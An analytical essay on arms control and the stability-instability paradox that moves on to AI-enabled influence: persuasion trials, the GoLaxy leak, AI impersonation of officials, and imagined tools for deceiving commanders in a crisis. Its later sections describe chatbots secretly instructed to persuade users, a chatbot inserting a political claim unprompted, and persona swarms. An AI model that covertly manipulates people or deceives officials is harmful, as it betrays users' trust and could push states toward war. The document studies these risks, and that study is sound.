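In a 1978 article, Jervis argued that wars become more likely when technology, geography and politics make attacking cheaper and more effective. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, Fearon (1997) ranked it among the most influential articles on international relations of the previous 25 years.

By 1991 Jervis was giving more weight to politics. He wrote that states fight over territory, dominance and rival nationalisms, and that arms control can do little about these. Vulnerable weapons cause fear only between states that already have some reason to fear each other. American arms controllers, for example, never worried that Britain's nuclear forces were vulnerable to an American attack, or even to a French one.

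The threshold for striking first depends partly on weapons, which determine how much better it is to attack than to be attacked. It also depends on how bad peace looks and how likely an attack seems, both of which are largely determined by politics. If relations are bad enough, war can come even when every missile is safe from attack. Soviet critics complained that the Americans studied the military causes of war and neglected the wider relationship between the two countries, and Jervis thought this criticism had considerable merit.

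The arms controllers' best answer is that governments can move missiles from silos to submarines, but can seldom end a conflict over territory or ideology just by deciding to. A minor cause of war may therefore deserve attention if it is one of the few that policy can change, provided that changing it doesn't make a more important cause worse.

Whether more stable forces make war less likely depends on which of two models of war is right. In the spiral model, each side arms for its own safety, fails to see how threatening this looks to the other, and takes the other's response as proof of hostility, so the remedy is reassurance. In deterrence theory, war starts because defenders seem too weak or hesitant to stop an aggressor, and preventing it takes strength and believable threats.

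Under both models, a state should make its threats and promises conditional on what its opponent does. But in practice the models often lead to opposite policies, because making an opponent's missiles safer from attack may calm a frightened government but embolden an aggressive one. Jervis observed that Schelling stressed the need to reassure when he wrote about arms control and the danger of looking weak when he wrote about deterrence.

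The two world wars are the usual examples, but Jervis added in a note that neither closely fits the model it is used to illustrate. A government has to guess which kind of opponent it faces, because in a crisis a frightened opponent and an aggressive one may both be moving troops.

### Disarmament, stability and advantage

In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) sorted arms controllers by what they think causes war. For those who blame influence groups, above all the arms industry and its allies in government, the purpose of arms control is disarmament. For those who blame certain weapons, the purpose is stability. For those who blame aggressive states, the purpose is advantage, which means keeping the powers content with the status quo stronger than those that want to overturn it.

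The argument for disarmament is as much about institutions as weapons. Arms firms lobby for confrontation because it sells weapons, and in time leaders and the public come to see war as normal. An agreement that shrinks these institutions weakens the lobby for war, so even a partial treaty is worth having as a step toward disarmament.

The main objection is that military establishments may result from conflict between states rather than cause it. If so, cutting them would leave the conflict in place and remove whatever was deterring the enemy. Disarmament talks between the world wars did not prevent the Second World War, while the superpowers stayed at peace with each other through the Cold War with enormous arsenals. Disarmers reply that the interwar talks never went far enough to be a fair test, and that the nuclear disarmament movement helped end the Cold War.

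Stability is a more modest aim, because negotiators do not have to reform society or decide which state is the aggressor. They only have to identify the weapons that reward striking first and limit those. Critics doubt that anyone can sort weapons this way, or that governments think in these terms when they make policy. Scholars also disagree about whether weapons that favour attack have driven great powers to war. Others argue that nuclear weapons have already made war between great powers unthinkable, so adjusting the arsenals adds little. But this assumes that enough weapons would survive an attack to retaliate with, which is what the arms controllers wanted to ensure.

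Arms control for advantage follows from deterrence theory, though it sounds cynical. If some states are bent on aggression, keeping them weaker can help keep the peace. Victors have often imposed such terms on the defeated, from Sparta's destruction of Athens's walls to the limits on German forces in the Treaty of Versailles.

A state that had not lost a war would have less obvious reasons to sign. Maurer suggests that it may misjudge the terms, that its leader may need an agreement for domestic reasons, or that each side may gain something different. The 1922 naval treaty gave the United States a lead of ten to six over Japan in battleships, but the Americans promised not to fortify their bases in the western Pacific, which gave Japan an advantage close to home.

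The biggest difficulty with this approach is deciding which states are aggressive. During the Cold War, scholars accused both superpowers of being ideologically driven and prone to war. Aggressive states may also be the most likely to cheat, as Germany and Japan did between the world wars.

Maurer doesn't choose among the three purposes, because he thinks none of them is obviously wrong. He shows that governments often avoid choosing too. For example, American officials who wanted stability and those who wanted an American advantage could both accept the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. Treaties are poor evidence for any one purpose, because supporters of all three can claim the same success.

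### Whether enemies can agree on limits

The strategist Colin Gray attacked the premise that governments can change their weapons by agreement. In *House of Cards* (1992) he argued that states likely to fight each other are too hostile to accept serious limits, while states friendly enough to accept them don't need them. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, repeats Gray's remark that arms control "works best when needed least" and gives the example that the United States neither wants nor needs such treaties with Britain and France.

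The end of the Cold War gives Gray some support. Jervis noted that arms control made unprecedented progress while the Soviet Union was liberalising under Gorbachev, and that enormous obstacles from Brezhnev's time vanished.

Trachtenberg adds that the great powers don't share an idea of stability. The United States wants to preserve the present international order. Russia and China want to replace that order, which a stable balance would protect. He thinks Moscow signed the 1972 treaty on missile defences to hold back American technology, and notes that the largest Soviet build-up of missiles suited to destroying other missiles came afterwards.

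Schelling's theory requires only that rivals share an interest in avoiding particular disasters. This argument wrongly equates that interest with a shared view of the world. A government can want to overturn the international order and still not want a false alarm to start a nuclear war. The expiry of New START also doesn't show that Moscow rejects all limits, since Putin had offered to keep observing the main ones.

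Trachtenberg is more persuasive when he says that Russia and China will escalate a crisis if they expect to gain from it, while the United States looks for a way out. A state that uses the fear of war to get concessions has a reason to resist measures that would make crises safer.

The agreements of the 1960s are the best evidence against Gray. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) traces them to fears that Washington and Moscow shared. The two governments signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere in August 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had concluded from his failure in Cuba that confrontation was not working. The Soviet government dreaded a West German bomb, and Kennedy was willing to help prevent one. The ban made it much harder for any new country to develop a bomb.

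In 1966, after further Chinese nuclear tests and signs that India might follow, the United States and the Soviet Union compromised over NATO's nuclear arrangements, which cleared the way for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. This suggests that countries can reach agreements while they are still enemies, if they fear the same thing.

But Cameron's history also poses a problem for the theory of stability, because he finds that the wish for stable forces doesn't adequately explain these negotiations. The two governments were also trying to contain the German question, the spread of nuclear weapons and unrest within their own alliances. The United States kept improving its missiles throughout, partly to reassure its allies.

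In 1985 Schelling complained that negotiators were arguing about numbers of weapons while neglecting their accuracy, their speed and the number of warheads available for each target. The rivals had reached agreements, but often not on what his theory recommended. Cameron concludes that arms control helps to prevent war as part of a wider political accommodation, which fits Jervis's view that political conflict is the main cause of war.

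### The stability-instability paradox

If two nuclear rivals agree on forces that neither can destroy, they may feel safer about fighting each other with conventional weapons. This is the stability-instability paradox. Kroenig and Trager (2015), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, credit the military writer Basil Liddell Hart with stating the idea clearly in 1956. It later became associated with Glenn Snyder, who worked out the logic in a 1965 essay.

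American strategists worried mainly about Western Europe, which the United States had promised to defend, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Once Soviet missiles could survive an American attack and destroy American cities, the promise became harder to believe, and Soviet leaders might think they could invade without starting a nuclear war.

In a 1961 passage that Jervis quotes, Schelling and Halperin admitted that if fear of total war helps to prevent local wars, agreements that reduce this fear may make local wars more likely. They thought this could be "a reasonable price" for being safer from total war. Gray disagreed, writing in 1980 that the United States could not accept crisis stability so complete that it ruled out its own first use of nuclear weapons. So some American strategists also wanted less than full stability, which weakens Trachtenberg's contrast between the United States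 and its rivals.

The size of the drawback depends on how far the danger of nuclear escalation falls. In an invented example, a government expects to gain 10 from a war that stays limited and to lose 1,000 from one that turns nuclear.

| Chance that a limited war turns nuclear | Expected result of attacking | Decision | Resulting chance of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | A loss of about 10 | Stay at peace | None |
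| 0.5 per cent | A gain of about 5 | Attack | 0.5 per cent |
| 0.001 per cent | A gain of about 10 | Attack | 0.001 per cent |

An agreement that cuts the chance of escalation from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent makes nuclear war more likely in this example, because the government now starts a limited war it would otherwise have avoided. A much deeper cut makes nuclear war very unlikely, but the limited war still happens. The calculation assumes that the government knows the odds and that nuclear war can start only by escalation from the limited war. Schelling and Halperin were more concerned about other ways it could start.

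Jervis replied that the paradox would be strictly true only if fighting at one level could never spread to the next. Leaders know that it can spread. In the Cuban missile crisis, both sides feared losing control of events, and Kennedy felt urgency less because of Khrushchev's intentions than because somebody down the line might make a terrible mistake.

Protecting missiles reduces the incentive to strike first, but it doesn't prevent confusion, disobedience or bad luck. So Soviet leaders thinking of invading Western Europe would still have had good reason to fear a nuclear war. The United States could therefore leave Soviet missiles safe from attack without abandoning its allies.

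Jervis accepted an odd consequence of this reply. If the danger of losing control keeps governments cautious, arms control should not remove all of it. Leaders who thought crises were safe would feel freer to provoke them, and would then act more boldly to create enough danger to make the other side give way. Arms control could in principle reduce the danger too far, but Jervis doubted that any agreement would do so, because large military organisations are complicated and people are unpredictable.

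The risk of accidental escalation also affects how states fight. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* (2025) presents a formal model in which the strength of a state's conventional forces affects how long a war lasts, and therefore how likely it is to turn nuclear by accident. In the model, nuclear weapons make conflicts rarer but may make them more aggressive and decisive. States may also need larger conventional forces to deter an attack, so the risk that makes them cautious can raise their military spending even if there is no war.

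### Statistical tests

The best-known statistical support for the paradox came from Rauchhaus (2009), who compared pairs of states in which both, one or neither had nuclear weapons. Disputes and wars were more likely when only one state had them. When both did, the odds of war were much lower, but the states took more risks in minor disputes.

Earlier work had implied that two nuclear states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. Bell and Miller (2015) reran that analysis with better methods in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*. They found that such pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars, and were neither more nor less belligerent at low levels of conflict.

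In an earlier account of the work, Bell and Miller (2013) traced the huge estimate to a computational error. They also pointed out that nuclear states have other reasons not to fight, such as the distance between them. The evidence for extra low-level conflict largely disappeared once they accounted for how often the same pairs of states had clashed before both had nuclear weapons.

Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, objected that both studies compared nuclear rivals with every other pair of states. A pair that was never likely to fight, such as Botswana and Costa Rica, therefore counts as much as any other in estimating how India and Pakistan would have behaved without nuclear weapons. The nuclear pairs are also mixed, since 25 of the 44 in their data had no conflict, including allies such as Britain and France.

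Bailo and Goldsmith instead compared each rivalry's record of conflict after both sides had nuclear weapons with that of an artificial counterpart. They built the counterpart by combining other pairs of states, weighted so that the mixture matched the rivalry's record before both sides had the weapons. Of the three rivalries, only India and Pakistan fitted the paradox, with more conflict than their counterpart after 1990. China and India did not have more after 1988, nor did North Korea and the United States after 2006, though this last comparison is the weakest because it covers only a few years.

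The result for India and Pakistan supports the paradox less than it appears to. In 1999 the two countries fought a small war at Kargil, in Kashmir. Bailo and Goldsmith cite a later model by Powell in which the danger of escalation made that war possible. Pakistan was weaker but cared more about Kashmir, and it could start fighting because the risk of nuclear war kept India from using its larger army. If that is right, the fighting came from nuclear instability, and more stable forces would have given Pakistan less protection.

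Most of these tests measure whether states have nuclear weapons, but Snyder's claim was about how stable the balance between them is. Kroenig and Trager come closer to testing it. They looked only at pairs of nuclear states between 1950 and 1992, and called a pair stable if each state could reliably deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland. Stable pairs were 950 per cent more likely (more than ten times as likely) to have a militarised dispute, which can be anything from a threat of force to a war.

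This is the strongest statistical evidence for the paradox, but it rests on only 46 disputes and a crude measure. Under this measure, a pair of states becomes stable when the weaker side gains a reliable way to retaliate. An agreement between two established nuclear powers might make a much smaller change, such as sending more submarines to sea or taking warheads off missiles. The evidence therefore gives some reason to expect more small conflicts when a state first becomes able to retaliate, but much less reason to expect them when a treaty makes two already secure forces a little more secure.

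### Hostile acts below the level of war

Two states that fear nuclear war, and fear that ordinary fighting could lead to it, have a reason to compete in ways that carry little risk of either. Atwell and Logan (2026) argue in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* that earlier studies gave mixed results because they overlooked this indirect conflict. After adding a measure of it to the data, Atwell and Logan found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to engage in it.

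The Irregular Warfare Initiative's podcast episode on the study, *The Wars Nuclear Weapons Don't Prevent*, counts proxy wars, help for other countries' forces, covert action and cyber operations as indirect conflict. *Nuclear Stability-Cyber Instability* also reports statistical tests in which the paradox extends to cyber conflict between states.

Influence operations are another cheap way to harm a rival without fighting it. By the same logic, they should be more common between nuclear rivals than between rivals without nuclear weapons. The evidence from proxy wars and hacking supports this only by analogy. Nuclear states also tend to have large intelligence services and worldwide interests, which could produce the same pattern.

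It is less clear that more stable nuclear forces would lead to more influence operations. A network of false accounts that argues with foreign voters is already so unlikely to cause a nuclear war that lowering the risk further would hardly affect a government's decision to use it. The paradox matters more for operations that could start a crisis themselves, such as deceiving an officer on alert duty or convincing a government that its neighbour has mobilised. Fear of escalation is a serious reason not to attempt these, and that fear would be weaker if both sides' missiles were safe from attack and neither side was under pressure to fire.

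## What AI-enabled influence can do

AI-enabled influence includes both arguing with foreign voters and deceiving an officer on alert duty, which need different tools and carry different dangers. AI contributes four capabilities. Persuasion in conversation changes a person's opinion through an exchange of messages. Mass production turns out large amounts of content and runs false personas, which are invented people with their own accounts. Imitation copies a real person's face or voice. Targeted deception misleads a few officials or commanders about a matter they have to decide. Researchers have measured persuasion in large trials, and leaked documents reveal a good deal about mass production. The evidence on imitation and targeted deception consists mostly of single incidents.

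### Persuasion in conversation

In most trials of AI persuasion, researchers pay people to take a survey that asks what they think about a political question. The participants then discuss the question in writing with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, and answer it again. A control group has no such conversation, and researchers treat the difference between the groups as the chatbot's effect.

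Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested how well 19 language models could persuade tens of thousands of British adults on 707 political issues. The most persuasive model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved average agreement by nearly 12 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word written message. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

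That trial appeared in Science in December 2025. Nature published a trial about elections by Lin and colleagues the same month. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarises it. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the gain lasted a month. David Rand, who worked on both trials, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. The effect reached double figures on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, probably because fewer voters had a settled view.

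Newer chatbots persuade people better, relative to video advertisements, than earlier ones did. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found two Claude models no more persuasive than videos of people making the same case. By August 2025 the result had changed. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested how well four models could persuade people that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that state residents pay. The models raised support by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a video advertisement.

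AI has also been more persuasive than professional persuaders and competitive debaters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but the AI still beat them by 4.6 points. Speed seems to explain most of its lead, since a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words and the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

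The effect fades, however. When the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A government that wanted to sway a foreign election this way would have to reach voters shortly before they voted, or keep talking to them.

Changing what people do differs from changing what they think. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking with an AI for about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Opinions moved mainly among people who had not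 supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A state that wants unrest abroad might therefore do better to stir up sympathisers than to convert opponents, though signing a petition is much easier and less risky than joining a riot.

### What makes a model more persuasive

In the 2025 trial by Hackenburg and colleagues, models were most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence, with an effect of 10.6 points, against 8.3 when simply told to be as persuasive as possible. The instruction to supply facts also made the most persuasive models less accurate. Fact-checking rated 62 per cent of GPT-4o's claims as accurate under this instruction and 78 per cent under others. Telling a model to invent information did not make it any more persuasive, so the number of claims seems to matter more than whether they are true. In the contest with the debaters,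 participants' sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

The advantage of facts does not hold for every model. In the comparison with advertisements, the same instruction helped Claude and Grok slightly but cut GPT-4.1's effect from about 17 points to 13.

A model's training affects its persuasiveness more than its size does. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that ten times as much computing power adds about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. They also had a second model pick the most promising of at least 12 draft replies from a small, freely available model at each turn. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with an earlier version of GPT-4o. Such small models can run on a laptop, so a government does not need a leading AI industry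 to have a persuasive chatbot.

Tailoring the argument to the individual, which people often fear most, added less than a point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. It found no clear gain from interaction either, which conflicts with the larger British trial. The personal details used in that trial were the participant's stated view and reasons and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party. An intelligence service would know much more about a minister, so these results are weak evidence of what it could do with a full dossier.

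### When people can look away

All these participants were paid to take part. In ordinary life, people have to come across a political message and give it their attention before it can persuade them, and most have other things to do.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) compared hidden and open persuasion by AI. They built a chatbot for 3,160 American voters to use for their own purposes over eight weeks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other users kept an ordinary chatbot throughout, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation in a survey. The hidden campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a twentieth of a point on a five-point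 scale. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about half a point. If the question had been on a ballot, the hidden campaign would have changed the vote by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation by 21.

Part of this tenfold gap comes from low exposure. Four in ten targeted users never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to the site. The instruction raised the share of users who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people the argument reached, a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. So low exposure accounts for a factor of about two and the weakness of the message for a factor of about five. A typical hidden pitch was 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

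A company could make its chatbot push harder, but users would notice. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, and it was in the news within days. Even the restrained campaign made users slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. The experiment covered only one issue, and its designers used only instructions and did not train the model to persuade. A determined government might do better, though probably not ten times better without users noticing.

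Getting people to talk to an openly political chatbot is also hard. In a 2025 study, Chen and colleagues advertised one on Meta's social networks and offered a dollar for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages.

The same study estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by video advertisement, but its assumptions favour the chatbot. It assumed that a chatbot keeps all of its survey effect in real life and that an advertisement keeps only 1 per cent, the lowest guess from a panel of 12 experts. The experts' median guess was 14 per cent. An advertisement costs about 5 cents per view and had a lasting survey effect of about 5 points, so at 14 per cent it would persuade 0.7 per cent of viewers, at about $7 per persuaded voter.

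### False personas and the GoLaxy documents

Mass-produced posts reach people who are looking for something else, so nobody has to be persuaded to start a conversation. The best evidence of how a state might organise mass production comes from nearly 400 pages of internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, two researchers at Vanderbilt University, made them public in August 2025. A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy in 2010, and the researchers say the company has worked with senior intelligence, party and military bodies. Defense One (2025) noted that nobody had publicly confirmed direct government control.

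Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025) describes evidence that GoLaxy apparently used AI-driven propaganda in Hong Kong and Taiwan to shape opinion and suppress dissent. GoLaxy denied providing technical support for activities in either place. According to an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), the company had collected profiles of more than 5,000 accounts belonging to Taiwanese people, maps of Taiwan's government institutions with their political leanings, and files on at least 117 members of the US Congress. Its active operations appeared to be confined to the Indo-Pacific. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) reports that GoLaxy presented its system as a response to Western-led information operations, which fits the usual pattern of a security dilemma, where each side sees its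 own measures as defensive.

GoLaxy seems to have achieved less than it set out to do. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg 2026) describes the company as part of a large Chinese industry that monitors and steers public opinion, mostly at home, for customers that include courts, hospitals and tax offices. The industry's "smart" commenting systems still depend on people, and one such system is largely a tool for supervising staff. Researchers who examined the false accounts in GoLaxy's files found that they were at an early stage of development and not yet part of sophisticated campaigns. Fully autonomous systems were still mostly in testing. Ohlberg thinks AI helps Chinese firms most with languages, because they have few people who can write convincingly for foreigners.

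Reports from AI companies also describe modest uses. The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) reports that OpenAI found China-linked users asking ChatGPT when to post for the most attention and how to collect profiles and follower lists from X and Bluesky. The users also had it write a performance review detailing their own steps. A Russian-linked news site gained more from AI. Researchers at Clemson University found that after adopting it, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers found them as persuasive as before.

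None of this evidence shows how many people changed their minds. Outsiders also find it harder to observe influence operations. Researchers in a Lawfare discussion of GoLaxy linked this to social media companies' cuts to the teams that look for false accounts.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), published in Science in 2026, expects more capable systems, in which groups of AI agents run many personas together, imitate how people behave in communities and adapt as they go. Such a swarm could make a rare opinion look popular, and would lack the repetition that gives ordinary bot networks away. The paper treats the danger as emerging and its effect as unsettled. In October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a study of Mali and Ethiopia, still called swarms a plausible near-future step. It asked researchers to work out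 observable signs of one, such as persistence, coordination and the division of tasks.

### Imitation and the deception of officials

AI can imitate someion the target already trusts, which can persuade them without a long argument. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were AI imitations of his colleagues. In July 2025 the US State Department warned its diplomats that someone had used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, and had contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. American officials described the attempts as unsuccessful and not very sophisticated.

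These cases show that imitation can fool a professional and that somebody has tried it on ministers. Such a forgery would be most dangerous during a military crisis. The cases can't be used to estimate how often imitation succeeds, because victims who never find out don't report it and embarrassed ones may keep quiet.

The persuasion trials don't show how easily AI could deceive an official, because they tested members of the public on matters of opinion. An official is easier to reach than a voter, because his job includes reading incoming messages that a voter could ignore. But he may also be harder to deceive, because he may have colleagues, secure telephones and other sources to check against. How easily AI could deceive him depends largely on whether he has time to use them.

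### Whether reach matters more than supply

Sceptics argue that propaganda was already plentiful, and that influence is limited by how many people see a message, pay attention and trust its source, which AI does little to change. The field experiment and the failed advertisements support this view. So do Anthropic figures, cited by Velez and colleagues, showing that only about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting in the last week of September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. People can also learn to be wary. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) found that a short warning that chatbots can be told to persuade, and may present facts selectively, cut the change in people's beliefs by about half.

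Even a one-point shift can decide a close election, as Velez and colleagues concede, and people increasingly use chatbots in their daily lives. Labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't seem to weaken it. Some propaganda also isn't meant to persuade. Chinese bot networks have tried to drown out news of protests and have harassed dissidents, and the supply of content matters a great deal for both. Deception can also work by fooling a single commander, without reaching a mass audience.

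For now, the sceptics have the stronger argument about AI's effect on mass opinion. But little of their evidence concerns the deception of officials, which matters more for the risk of war.

Earlier forecasts have a similarly mixed record. In 2023 Josh Goldstein and colleagues predicted that language models would make influence operations cheaper, open them to more actors and allow personal conversations on a large scale. Production has become cheaper, and the conversations do persuade people who agree to have them, but no documented operation has held them on a scale that demonstrably influenced a foreign public. The same year Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" before it was superhuman in general. In written conversations with paid strangers, AI has now beaten the best human persuaders researchers could recruit.

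In the table below, the figures for conversation come from the trials. Most of the other entries are judgements based on the cases above.

| Capability | Speed | Size of effect | Cost | How easily the source is traced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion in conversation | Minutes per person | Roughly 2 to 20 points just after a paid conversation; about 2 points five to ten months later; about 1 point when hidden in ordinary use | About 5 cents of computing per conversation, or $2 to $4 with the cost of finding a willing person | Fairly easily for a public chatbot, which auditors can test; harder for private messages from a false persona |
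| Mass production of content and personas | Seconds per post; longer to build believable accounts | More output, with no loss of persuasiveness at one Russian-linked site; effect on public opinion unknown | Low per post; staff and accounts probably cost more than the writing | With difficulty; much of the best evidence comes from a leak and from AI companies' own records |
| Imitation of faces and voices | Hours or less to make; works until somebody checks | Large in single cases, such as the $25 million fraud; average unknown | Low | The person imitated can expose the fake quickly, but finding its maker is harder |
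| Deception of a few officials or commanders | Possibly weeks to prepare; minutes to take effect | Unknown; depends on the decision at stake | Higher per target, because it requires knowledge of the person and the organisation | With difficulty, since the target may be the only one to see the message |

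## Whether influence gives an advantage to the side that uses it first

AI-enabled influence can upset crisis stability only if it changes what a government expects from attacking or from waiting. Using influence first may give a government an advantage without changing those expectations. For example, it may gain by getting its version of events to foreign voters before its rival does, but have no more reason to attack than before.

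### Four conditions

Influence gives a government a reason to attack first if four conditions hold. The influence must weaken the other side's ability to respond, for instance by confusing its leaders, dividing its allies or turning its officers. It must work within the hours or days of a crisis. The government must lose the chance to use it by waiting. Finally, leaders must believe that the first three conditions hold.

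In the earlier formula, a state strikes when w, its estimate of the chance that the enemy will attack, exceeds (P − F)/(P − S), where P, F and S are its payoffs from peace, striking first and being struck. A tool that weakens the enemy's response raises F. If the tool works just as well for a government already under attack, it also raises S, and the state has less reason to strike first.

Belief matters most, because leaders act on what they expect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that even unjustified worries about a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis. *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (Tucker, 2026) reports that an American special operations leader already takes the danger seriously. An official who fears enemy deception expects to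 do worse if the enemy moves first, which lowers S, while trust in his own side's deception raises F because he expects to do better by attacking.

### Three imagined tools

The table starts from the earlier case in which striking first helps a lot and adds three imagined tools. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Case | P | F | S | Strike when w exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No influence tool | 0 | −60 | −100 | 0.60 |
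| Opinion moves a few points over months (seen by the target) | −5 | −60 | −100 | 0.58 |
| Three-day delay, only one side has the tool | 0 | −45 | −100 | 0.45 |
| Three-day delay, both sides have it | 0 | −45 | −115 | 0.39 |
| Commanders ignore orders, but only if the tool's owner attacks first | 0 | −20 | −100 | 0.20 |
| Commanders ignore orders, and the tool also works in reply | 0 | −20 | −60 | 0.33 |

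Suppose a government can move public opinion in a rival country by a few points over several months. The rival's missiles and officers stay the same, so F and S hardly change, and most crises would end before the campaign had any effect. The rival may like its peacetime prospects a little less, which lowers P slightly. w could rise or fall, depending on whether the campaign makes the public more or less willing to fight.

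A tool that delayed an alliance's decision by three days would be more dangerous. A wargame in December 2025 suggests what an attacker might gain from such a delay. The newspaper Die Welt and military researchers at Helmut Schmidt University in Germany simulated a Russian move into Lithuania, with 16 participants. The Russian side claimed a humanitarian crisis in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory cut off from the rest of the country. According to NDTV's *In wargame simulation, Russia invades a European country, then this happens*, this claim created enough uncertainty for the United States to avoid invoking Article 5, NATO's promise of mutual defence. Meduza's *He played Putin and broke NATO in three days* (2026) recounts that, in the game, Russian troops moved through NATO territory unchallenged for three days and took the city of Marijampole.

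The Estonian ambassador to London called the exercise "frankly insulting", according to ERR News' *German wargame simulating Baltic attack dismissed as 'insulting' and 'nonsense'*. One game with 16 players can't show how NATO would behave, and a government could invent a humanitarian crisis without AI. But the exercise does show why an attacker would want the delay, which raises F by letting the attacker seize a town before help arrives. If both sides have such a tool, each also expects to suffer more from being attacked, so S falls. An alliance that fears a delay may let its commanders mobilise earlier, and earlier mobilisation raises its opponent's w. This reasoning doesn't extend to nuclear retaliation, because a nuclear power can fire back without waiting for its allies to agree.

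The Russian side in the exercise seems to have attacked because it saw an opportunity, rather than to pre-empt an attack. If so, F was above P, and safer missiles would not have prevented its attack. Allies could do more by deciding in advance how to respond.

Deception that hides an attack also raises F. Before the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Israeli generals kept their cars out of their usual parking spots at headquarters. A senior Israeli official told NPR that American warplanes stood in southern Israel as a distraction while Israeli jets prepared at a base in the north (*Old-school tricks and AI tech are weapons in the Iran war*, 2026).

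In the earlier example of surprise attack, victory was worth 1.25, peace 1 and a failed attack 0, so attacking was better than peace only if the chance of surprise was above 80 per cent. If AI-made decoys raised that chance from 60 to 90 per cent, the expected value of attacking would rise from 0.75 to about 1.13, more than the value of peace. It is unclear how much AI would add to tricks that already work with parked cars.

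A tool that persuaded enemy commanders to ignore orders would come closest to a nuclear first strike, because missiles that nobody will launch are as useless as destroyed ones. F would rise steeply. The owner's w might fall, since commanders who ignore an order to retaliate would presumably also ignore an order to attack. The target would be in the opposite position, because if it suspected that somebody was persuading its officers to disobey, it would have a reason to act while they still obeyed.

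But the tool would have to be almost perfect. Suppose the enemy has ten missile submarines and the tool has an 80 per cent chance of getting each captain to refuse to fire, independently of the others. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, and on average two would obey. Even if the tool had a 99 per cent chance with each captain, there would be almost a one in ten chance that at least one would fire. The attacker also couldn't test the tool on real captains without risking discovery.

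Israel has tried to turn enemy officers by simpler means. Hours after its first strikes on Iran on 13 June 2025, an Israeli caller gave an Iranian general 12 hours to flee with his family and ordered him to record a video renouncing the regime. The call was part of a campaign against more than 20 officials, according to a Washington Post report that Iran International summarised. When war began in February 2026, Israel hacked a prayer app to urge Iranian soldiers to defect, an Israeli official told NPR.

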